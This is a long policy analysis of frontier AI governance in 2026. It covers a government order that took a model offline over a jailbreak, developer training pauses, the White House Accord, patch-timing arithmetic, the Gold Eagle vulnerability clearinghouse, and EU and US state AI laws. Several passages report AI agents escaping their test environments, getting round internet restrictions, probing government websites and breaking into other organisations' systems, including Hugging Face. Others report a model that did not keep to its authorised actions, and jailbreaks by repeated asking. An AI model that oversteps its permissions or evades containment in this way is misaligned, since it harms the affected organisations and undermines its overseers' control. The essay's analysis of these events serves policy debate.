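Rozenshtein argues that Congress should write standards and a defined process into law if the government is going to switch models on and off. He calls Lutnick's letter "standardless". Anthropic, which wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, complained that this order followed no process that was transparent, fair or based on technical facts. The argument is that officials without settled rules still intervene, but unpredictably.

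Much of what happened in June fits that description. The government raised no objection before Fable's release, then banned it three days later. Companies learned from an anonymous official who spoke to Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration. Bloomberg reported that companies didn't know whom in the government to notify about a new model, how early to do it or what to include. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati found growing confusion across the industry. The think tank CEPA calls the government's logic opaque. Politics may also have played a part. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order against a company his department was fighting in court, though Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes.

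Defenders of discretion can answer that such a threat develops faster than lawmakers can act. Bessent heard about the jailbreak on Thursday, and the model was offline on Friday night. If the jailbreak had been as bad as officials feared, each day of consultation would have given attackers another day to use it. Lawmakers also could not easily have written the right test in advance, because in June the industry had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity.

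Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun to draft a framework for scoring jailbreaks. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's jailbreak would probably score low on the first two. It might score high on the others, because Anthropic describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. If it had existed earlier, the framework would have given the two sides something definite to argue about, but someone would still have had to decide which scores mattered most.

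The need for speed is a good reason to give officials an emergency power, but a much weaker reason not to write that power into law. Under ARI's 72-hour limit on emergency orders, Fable could still have gone offline on Friday night, but the government would have had to show a judge some evidence by Monday. The law could also have allowed a narrower remedy. The dispute ended with one new filter, and letting the government demand such a filter while the model stayed online would have spared most users the outage.

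This doesn't prove that a statute would have made the decision fair. A hostile administration can also abuse written powers, and two cases from one summer under one president aren't enough to separate the effect of missing rules from the effect of bad relations. But a statute would make it possible to find out whether the decision was fair, because a judge would know what the government had to prove. The next developer would also know what to avoid.

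### Pauses that nobody ordered

Developers sometimes act on warnings without an order. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*. In September it paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked this pause to an agent that got round its internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, which leaves that judgement to OpenAI.

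Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This is the best evidence for self-restraint. OpenAI gave up a product it could soon have sold, because of a fault it had found itself and outsiders might never have heard about.

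Anthropic took similar steps after disclosing that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. In a post of 31 August, it said it had stopped external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

But Anthropic had weakened its most important promise six months earlier. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. A company in a close race would rarely have such a lead, so the promise now lapses when the public would most need it. Competitive pressure was a serious reason for the change, and supporters of binding rules cite the same pressure when they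 argue that everyone should have to stop together.

The August pauses contradict the February change less than they seem to. Pausing some training environments for a few weeks is a much smaller step than pausing development, and OpenAI was also holding back some training that month, so Anthropic risked less by slowing down. Companies seem able to restrain themselves briefly after a public embarrassment. None of these pauses shows that a company would stop for a year, or stop while its main competitor kept going.

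The pauses are also weak evidence of how a developer under less scrutiny would act. By the end of September, the FTC, a Senate inquiry and much of the press were examining OpenAI's safety record, and the company was preparing for a possible share sale. Its restraint may have been sincere, but it also had practical reasons to be careful. Oversight under existing law deserves some credit for that, even though no official ordered the pauses. A little-known company with no recent incident and no shares to sell could find the same fault as OpenAI did and release the model anyway. Outsiders wouldn't know that it had faced a choice, so the public record of pauses may make the industry look more careful than it is.

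### The White House Accord

The administration has tried to make this kind of restraint a standing promise. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks that each company should set up.

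1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from getting into other people's systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

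The fourth layer addresses cases where a developer finds a danger but doesn't stop it. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May and the tests continued, so a rule that sends such warnings to the board could be useful. The Accord also covers training, which the June order's pre-release review mostly does not.

But it creates no legal duty and sets no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The text says it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Until then, the FTC might be able to treat a broken promise as deception if a company had used that promise to reassure customers. That would be easier if the promises were specific, but most let each company decide what controls are adequate.

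In early October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce controls that keep models from getting into systems unexpectedly. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By the same date each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

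The auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably audit against, which is an odd order. The wording on the board meeting is so weak that a company could miss the date without breaking its word. The dates are still an improvement on the 2023 White House commitments, which nobody set up a way to monitor, because outsiders can at least ask each company in January for the name of its auditor. The first date was still four weeks away when the White House announced the schedule, so there is no record yet of whether the companies have complied.

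Even full compliance by the end of January would show only that the companies had set up their oversight arrangements. The harder test will come when an auditor or an internal team reports a serious problem just before a profitable release. If the board delays the release in response, the Accord will have achieved something that the June order can't require. The public may never learn of a decision to go ahead anyway, because none of the announced milestones requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. Microsoft, which lets CAISI test its models, has not signed the Accord, and neither has any Chinese developer. Most of the companies that signed were already under close scrutiny from reporters and investigators.

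## Can security research and early access for defenders outpace attackers?

Unlike testing and oversight, defensive research can protect people even if AI developers don't change what they do. A hospital that has repaired a software flaw, for example, has less to fear from anyone who uses a model to look for it. Supporters of the light-touch package hope such research can replace many of the restrictions their opponents want. Defenders would use the newest models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers find them, while other researchers would make the models harder to steal or misuse.

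The plan depends on speed. Let *A* be the time between defenders getting a new capability and attackers getting it too. In that time defenders have to find a flaw (*F*), write a repair (*R*) and install it (*I*). They come out ahead only if

*A* > *F* + *R* + *I*.

Early access and better security at AI companies lengthen *A*. AI tools that find and fix bugs shorten *F* and *R*. Very little so far shortens *I*.

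### Fourteen hundred repairs in a month

Microsoft releases most of its security patches on one Tuesday a month. In July 2026 it fixed at least 570 flaws, almost three times as many as in June, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches a Record 570 Security Flaws* (2026). TechRadar's *Microsoft September 2026 Patch Tuesday fixes nearly a thousand flaws* (2026) counted 974 in September. October's total of 1,411 exceeded the total for all of 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026) attributes the surge to Microsoft's use of AI to search its own code.

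These figures are the best evidence that AI-aided repair works. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that attackers were already exploiting only one of October's flaws, so Microsoft apparently got to nearly all the others first. But nobody knows how many flaws remain. The monthly totals should eventually fall, giving defenders a lasting advantage, if old software contains a limited number of flaws and companies check new code before selling it. But if each better model finds flaws that the previous one missed, defenders will have to race attackers to them every time a new model is released. The totals are still rising, which is consistent with both possibilities.

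Microsoft's customers then have to install the patches. Many companies first test patches in case they break other software, and Krebs on Security describes the strain that such large batches put on the people who do this. In a survey by the security company Socura, 22% of British security chiefs admitted to calling in sick or booking a holiday to avoid Patch Tuesday.

Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra advises defenders to start with the flaws that attackers are known to use. By mid-October Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 flaws in 2026, and only 26 Microsoft flaws had appeared that year on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. The advice is sensible for a team that can't fix everything, but it depends on most of the other flaws staying unused. Microsoft also rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, assuming they are humans with limited time. Satnam Narang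 of Tenable, another security company, points out that Anthropic's Mythos Preview wrote working demonstrations of attacks for 13 of 14 flaws rated "less likely" or "unlikely".

A patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. According to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), hackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into an attack within minutes. Attackers never exploit most flaws, but for those they did exploit, the security company Mandiant said in March that patches came out an average of seven days after the attacks they were supposed to prevent.

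Even a patch that arrives in time may go uninstalled. *Cisco BroadWorks and Openwave Flaws Actively Exploited Despite Available Patches* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a case in which CISA gave federal agencies until November 24 to install the patches. At the start of that month, CISA had added two flaws in Ivanti's remote-access software to its list of exploited flaws, according to *CISA to federal agencies* (Zorz, 2026). Civilian federal agencies have to meet CISA's deadlines, but a private hospital doesn't, even though its network may have the same flaw.

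### Who gets the model first

Anthropic gives selected defenders early access through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI does so through Daybreak. Executive Order 14409 gives the government a role in choosing the trusted partners. Its Federal Register text also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

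Early access benefits software makers and organisations such as hospitals in very different ways. A company that makes a web browser can use the model to find a flaw, repair it and send the repair to millions of people outside the programme. A rural hospital mostly runs software it can't change. It might use the model to learn that a scanner is vulnerable, but it would still need the manufacturer to repair it, and may not have anyone with the time to ask. A technician and a budget for replacing equipment would probably help the hospital more than early access.

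Outsiders can't check which trusted partners get early access to AI models. In *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), Protect Democracy, an advocacy group that later sued for the records, complained in August that the partners cleared during the Anthropic dispute had not been disclosed. On 30 October the government refused to release any records. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government's letter lists 28 messages to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September that name partners cleared for access to a model before its release. The government said it took the names from confidential customer lists.

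There is a reasonable argument for this secrecy, since a foreign spy could use a list of partners to work out whom to hack to reach the model. But if officials start from developers' customer lists, they will tend to choose organisations that already buy from AI companies, which are unlikely to be the worst defended.

Defenders' head start may also be short. OpenAI's partners had GPT-5.6 to themselves for 13 days. Partners with access to Mythos Preview had about two months before Anthropic released Fable, which has stronger safeguards, to the public.

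### Four to seven months

Attackers may not get a capability on the day a company releases it, because the company can refuse dangerous requests and ban people who make them. Once someone publishes an equally good open-weight model, attackers can avoid those controls. The gap between the best closed and open-weight models is therefore a reasonable first estimate of *A*.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months. The institute gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and tested them on attacks against simulated networks, including the 32-step attack that Mythos Preview had completed in April. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models of February. In the 32-step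 attack it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse in the simulated network. For most of 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with either of the Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker can make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, which can make up for some lack of skill.

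UK AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. A joint test by UK AISI and CAISI gave part of the answer within weeks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, about three months after UK AISI had reported three in ten for Mythos Preview. But Kimi K3 averaged only 17 steps, against 22 for Mythos Preview in April. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target system, while the leading American models did so for 20 of the flaws. An open model can apparently match a leading model's result within months, though not reliably, and still be far behind on the hardest tasks.

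The estimated four to seven months is roughly 120 to 210 days. If, for illustration, defenders need 30 days to find a flaw and 30 to write and test the repair, 60 to 150 days remain for installation. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch became available to fix half of their flaws on CISA's exploited list. If they kept fixing the remainder at the same rate, the share still open after *t* days would be 2<sup>−*t*/55</sup>.

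| Time left for installation | Share of flaws still open |
|---|---|
| 60 days (four-month gap) | 47% |
| 73 days (four-month gap plus 13 days of early access) | 40% |
| 120 days (four-month gap plus two months of early access) | 22% |
| 150 days (seven-month gap) | 15% |

Only operators who patch quickly meet the condition, and the table probably overstates how fast the slow ones patch. Verizon found about 8% of the flaws still open after a year, while the formula gives 1%, so some organisations hardly patch at all. Verizon's figures cover all kinds of organisation, but hospitals and utilities face particular obstacles. A hospital can't restart a monitor while a patient is attached to it, and a water company may run control equipment that was built for it alone. Operators who can't patch such a system can sometimes disconnect it from the internet, which is cruder but fast.

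The 13 days of early access that GPT-5.6's partners received make little difference to these numbers, while two months more than halves the share left open. To protect the people who install patches as well as those who write them, early access has to last longer than a commercial developer will usually want to wait.

### A clearinghouse called Gold Eagle

The June order's main response to the large number of flaws was a clearinghouse, which the government named Gold Eagle. The Treasury had 30 days to set it up with help from the NSA and CISA, and the White House (2026) announced it on 14 July, 12 days late. Companies take part voluntarily. According to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026), officials wanted to stop everyone from scanning for the same flaws, confirm which ones were real, and have engineers from industry and government fix the most urgent first.

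Gold Eagle's software followed in August. The software checks incoming reports and discards duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). A report that passes opens a case in VINCE, an existing system coordinators use to tell a software maker about a flaw privately, so the maker can prepare a fix before the public finds out.

Little is publicly known about what Gold Eagle has achieved. The White House said at the launch that it had already begun to receive and prioritize flaws, but didn't say how many. It has never identified the participants, though Anthropic has said it would take part. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who reviewed the Fable jailbreak, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that officials should record a baseline immediately, "or nobody will ever know if this helped".

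She thinks the clearinghouse could be useful if it checked reports before they reached the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software, and then sent each repair to everyone who needed it. But she says the Carnegie Mellon University team that handles VINCE cases has too few analysts, and that without more money a report could wait weeks or months. A 60-day wait would use up all the time for installation in the four-month case above. A central store of unrepaired flaws is also a tempting target, because a single break-in would give a thief what would otherwise take break-ins at hundreds of companies.

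Alex Stamos, Corridor's security chief, sees no need for Gold Eagle. Private groups are doing similar work. The Linux Foundation runs one called Akrites with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, and the security company Chainguard set up another, Athena, with Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorgan Chase, as Cybersecurity Dive reports. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, sees a narrower role for the government. He thinks it can tell operators which flaws to repair first better than companies can, because it knows which ones foreign spies and criminal gangs are likely to target.

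Companies also have to trust the clearinghouse enough to report to it. Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, told GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that little is known about the legal protection companies would get, especially when they report a flaw that has no fix yet. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) linked their protection to the 2015 information-sharing law, which Congress has been renewing for a few months at a time. Senator Mark Warner objected to the voluntary design. At a hearing the day after Trump signed the order, he told Bessent that it would put the banking system and national security at risk, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Bessent replied that the order balanced innovation and safety well.

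### Theft and broken safeguards

All the estimates above assume that attackers have to wait for an open-weight model. If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights of a closed model on the day it is finished, *A* is zero and early access gives defenders no head start.

RAND's security scale starts with level 1, which stops amateurs, and level 2, which stops professionals who try many targets looking for an easy one. When RAND published the scale in 2024, it judged that level 5, which is needed to keep out China, was not yet achievable. Anthropic announced stronger protection when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but did not claim it could resist a state that targeted it specifically.

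Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, which shows how research can help defenders. For example, if the weights filled two terabytes and the connection allowed one megabyte a second, a thief would need 23 days to copy them, giving the security team a fair chance to notice. The measure is much weaker against an employee who can walk out with a disk or change the limit.

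Attackers can also jailbreak a closed model. In covert tests in spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office got past the safeguards of all four widely used chatbots it tried, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). It ran too few trials to measure how often such attempts succeed.

Imperfect safeguards can still be worth having because they slow attackers down and give the developer a chance to notice them. Safeguards on Anthropic's Fable may also have made Moonshot's Kimi K3 worse at hacking. Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build Kimi K3. Fable blocked advanced hacking requests, so the copied answers would have contained little about hacking. The Decoder suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 does so much better on general tests than on cyber ones. The accusation is unproven and concerns only one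 model, but if it is true, safeguards on a closed model lengthen *A* as well as stopping individual users, which would be a strong argument for spending more on them.

Safeguards on open-weight models are a harder problem, because anyone with the weights can usually remove them. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, UK AISI's testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times, without needing to remove the safeguards.

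### Cheap searches and scarce people

The June order provided no new money. Its instructions depend on funds Congress has already provided, and the White House budget office is to check whether any existing grants could go to people developing AI tools that detect flaws. The White House says Gold Eagle also runs on existing resources. CAISI has $10 million a year, a tenth of what Sexton wants for it. Private sums are larger. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April, it promised up to $100 million in credits for using its model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. At face value, the offer was about ten times CAISI's annual budget, though the credits cost Anthropic less than that to provide.

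The main shortage is of people who can judge a report, write to a volunteer programmer in another country, and help a water company install the fix. Computing power is less scarce. At $85 for a long attempt at UK AISI's simulated attack, $10 million would buy more than 100,000 attempts. CISA has employed many people with these skills, but it lost about a third of its staff in the budget cuts that Frazier and Rozenshtein want reversed. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the administration also ended an important way for the agency to work with industry and froze many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators. Stamos would rehire the staff and rebuild those relationships before creating anything new.

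The order directs the federal personnel office to expand a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists. But the administration has asked for faster defence while weakening the agency best placed to provide it, which is a serious weakness in the American version of the light-touch package. This isn't an argument for binding rules on developers, because imposing a duty on OpenAI would not supply rural hospitals with technicians.

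### Where nobody can send a patch

Software is unusually easy to repair. A company can write one patch and copy it to a million computers overnight at almost no cost, and each computer is then safe from that flaw. When the weakness is in the human body, it is much harder for defenders to protect people before attackers can exploit it.

Defenders' head start appears to be no longer in biology than in hacking. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models now outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions and at troubleshooting laboratory work. Citing outside data, it puts the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorization, which was exceptionally fast, and distribution took far longer. Scientists also cannot start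 on a vaccine for a new pathogen until they have identified it. Finding a weakness first is a great advantage in software, but it does little good if the fix takes longer than the head start.

Defenders can do better by protecting the supply of materials. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genes of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. But this screening can miss genes for proteins redesigned with AI. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) used AI protein-design software to rewrite harmful proteins on a computer, without making any, and screening programs missed many of the new versions. The researchers worked with the programs' makers on a patch before publishing, and the patched programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

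So a patch is possible in biology if there is a checkpoint where it can be installed, and in this case researchers found the weakness first. But the screen protects people only if suppliers use it. A customer turned away by one company can try another, so a single careless supplier can undo the work of all the others. Congress could make screening compulsory for every supplier without imposing any new duty on AI developers, so supporters of the light-touch package for AI have no reason to oppose it.

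Loss of control breaks the timing condition in another way. With hacking, defenders get a capable model some months before attackers do. If the model itself is the danger, it has the capability as soon as it exists, inside the company that trained it, so *A* is zero. Defences have to be ready before training produces that capability. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so no trusted partner had been able to prepare for it.

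The agents got out of their test environment through ordinary software flaws, which engineers can patch. Engineers can also retrain a model that misbehaves or switch it off, as long as they notice and it stays on their computers. But they don't have a fix for the tendency itself that they can trust to work in situations they haven't tested. Research may produce one, and Frazier and Rozenshtein are right that the government should pay for more of it, though there are no figures like Microsoft's to show that this research is keeping up.

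### Models from abroad

Supporters of the light-touch package have a strong argument against restricting models. American law can't stop the Chinese companies behind GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 from publishing weights, but a utility that has repaired its systems is safer from attacks using any model, whoever built it. Restricting American models could even hurt security if it kept the best tools from American defenders while attackers used foreign ones. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off OpenAI's agents in July.

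The reply is weaker as an argument against every kind of restriction, because early access is itself a restriction. Trusted partners have a head start only while the developer keeps the model from everybody else. Closed American models are also the first to reach a new level of hacking skill. If Chinese developers learn partly by copying them, what American companies release, and with which safeguards, affects how soon the rest of the world catches up. A law requiring developers to give software makers two months with a dangerous model before its release would not stop Moonshot, but it would give defenders more time before Moonshot's next model arrived.

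## What binding rules cost and what they have achieved so far

A law requiring developers to give software makers two months' access to a dangerous model would go further than any rule now in force in the United States or the European Union. Existing laws mostly require developers to publish documents and report accidents, and Illinois will soon require them to hire an auditor. The record of these laws is the closest thing to a test of the claim that broad rules do more harm than good, but it is an easy test to pass because the laws require fairly little.

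### Four laws

The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duties for general-purpose models. According to CSIS, a model trained with at least 10<sup>23</sup> operations needs technical documentation and a copyright policy. Heavier duties start at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, where the law treats a model as posing "systemic risk". The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can also classify a smaller model as a systemic risk.

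A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details and calls for outside evaluators, unless the model resembles one already considered safe or the developer can't find a qualified expert. In an interview reported by ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, described outside testing as an obligation under the Act itself. CSIS finds no such obligation in the Act's text, so this may become a dispute.

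| Law | Main duties | Deadline for reporting an incident | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
| California, S.B. 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | January 2026 |
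| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | January 2027 |
| Illinois, S.B. 315 | Publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Audits in 2028 |

None of the four laws requires regulators to approve a model before it goes on the market. The EU's law is the strictest because it allows the EU to take a model off the market after finding a violation.

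The laws also cover few models. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, had passed the Californian and New York threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. About fifteen more had passed the EU's threshold. California does, however, require large developers to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

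The laws differ more in their penalties than in their duties. The EU can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). California's limit is $1 million per violation, and the penalty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the fine for a single violation is always less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. New York's limits are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. By Shavell's reasoning, penalties this small do little to make a company weigh the risk of a catastrophe properly, though they may be enough to make it file a report.

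In September 2026 California added two laws on auditors. They create a public credential for independent verification organizations, much as Ball proposed, and require anyone who sells audits of compliance with the state's AI laws to register starting in 2029. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, developers still don't have to buy an audit, although having one may help them in a lawsuit.

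### What compliance costs

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical "high-risk" system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to have the system checked. Together, these costs come to 5% to 9% of the system's value. But the estimate was for products such as software that screens job applicants, and the Commission made it before the Act had any rules for general-purpose models, so it is almost no help in predicting what a frontier developer will pay.

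The US Commerce Department's estimate is more relevant. The department expected the reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed in 2024, and the government later dropped, to take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. Winter and Bullock thought five companies would have to report, so the average would be 1,000 hours each, or about half a year's work for one employee. That is much more than the occasional email they describe, but even at $200 an hour the whole industry would pay only $1 million a year. If the expected loss is $10 billion a year, as in the earlier illustration, the rule would cover its cost if it removed one ten-thousandth of the risk.

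Counting only reporting hours leaves out the cost of the tests. A law that required a developer to run evaluations it would otherwise skip, or to hold back a finished model, would cost far more than one that required it to describe what it already does.

Both figures are forecasts, and both come from bodies that wanted the rules. The Chamber of Progress, an industry association that opposed S.B. 53, predicted that it would make developers spend "significant time and resources" on hypothetical risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). The expert group that Newsom appointed after vetoing S.B. 1047 thought that well-targeted state rules could reduce the compliance burden, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. Developers' actual spending would be better evidence than these forecasts, but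 S.B. 53 will not have been in force for a full year until the end of December 2026. Some of that spending isn't new, because CSIS finds that the main developers already did much of what the laws require.

### Delay, relocation and incumbents

Companies have held products back from Europe because of its laws. In 2024 Meta declined to release an image-processing model in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment, and Apple postponed its AI features there. But Meta's objections were mainly about data protection and Apple's were about competition law, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had not yet taken effect. These cases show that digital regulation can delay a product in one region, but they are much weaker evidence about rules aimed at catastrophic risk.

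In the United States, the clearest interruptions of 2026 were the 18-day withdrawal of Fable and the 13-day wait for GPT-5.6's public release. Officials caused both without relying on a frontier-AI statute. S.B. 53 was in force the whole time, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing models every few months. Nobody can know how quickly they would have released models without the law, but a duty to publish a document can do little to slow a release.

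Investors have kept putting money into California since the law took effect. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90% of all American venture capital. The newspaper also says this was three times more than every other state combined, which would put the share nearer 75% or 80%. Half of the money was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were already based there, and venture capital figures don't show where engineers work. The law was also so light that it gave companies little reason to leave. S.B. 1047 would have been a better test of whether strict rules drive developers away, but it never took effect.

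Some evidence from privacy law supports the claim that rules protect incumbents. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) studied more than 27,000 websites before and after the EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation in 2018. Within a week, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration in that market rose by 17%, which mostly benefited Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted among advertising suppliers.

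The privacy law applied to companies of nearly every size, whereas the Californian and New York laws exempt start-ups from their heaviest duties. The privacy law is more comparable to the EU's lower tier. In August the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of them must be far smaller than OpenAI. If European rules favour incumbents, the effect will probably appear first among companies like these.

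### Would China take the lead?

Chinese AI developers already face binding rules, though people who warn that regulation would hand China the lead often write as if they had none. As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Since August 2023, China has also required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. This is closer to preclearance than anything in American or European law. More than 300 services had registered by the end of 2024.

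The Chinese system doesn't show that preclearance makes models safe. Much of the assessment concerns political content, and it doesn't cover models that a company only develops or uses internally. But companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have built strong models under it, so preclearance need not ruin an AI industry.

An American developer would lose up to two months of sales during the longest review under the American AI Security Act, which is 60 days. Sales help to pay for the next training run, but this is a much smaller loss than two months of progress. The developer could carry on training its next model while the NSA examined the current one, and Chinese developers that learn by copying a released model's answers would have to wait as well. If all work stopped instead, the review would use up between 30% and 50% of the US lead in hacking, since UK AISI put the leading open-weight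 models, which are Chinese, four to seven months behind the frontier.

UK AISI's estimate of the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025 and narrowed after S.B. 53 took effect. A critic could cite this against the law, but a disclosure law is an unlikely cause, and distillation or better research in China would explain the change more easily. No country has yet imposed a strict licensing law on leading frontier developers and then seen a rival overtake them, so the strongest version of the China argument is still a prediction, as is the claim that this wouldn't happen.

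### What the rules have produced

Developers have published the frameworks that California requires. In December 2025, for example, Anthropic released one written for S.B. 53. It is hard to say how much this has improved safety, because many companies had already promised such documents at the Seoul summit. A 2025 count cited by CSIS could serve as a baseline if someone repeats it in 2027. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, found that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism.

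The EU's incident reporting has had one clear success. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their summer break-ins before telling the public, officials said in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). OpenAI publicly announced its role at most five days after realising it, so the Commission heard within the Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission could not yet impose fines at the time.

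The success was only partial. In November Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission had received reports but still lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, so the case for making developers monitor their internal tests applies in Europe too.

California's emergency office will publish its first anonymised summary of incident reports in 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many reports developers have filed, if any.

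The Commission has used its new powers mainly to request information. On 29 August it sent its first binding requests, some of them about safety, outside evaluation and how developers monitor models after release. According to Mondaq, a company can be fined for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, and the AI Office may evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient. On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. It received their replies on 24 November and had imposed no penalty by early December, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who said formal proceedings could begin in December or January, but the Commission would confirm only that it had sent the requests.

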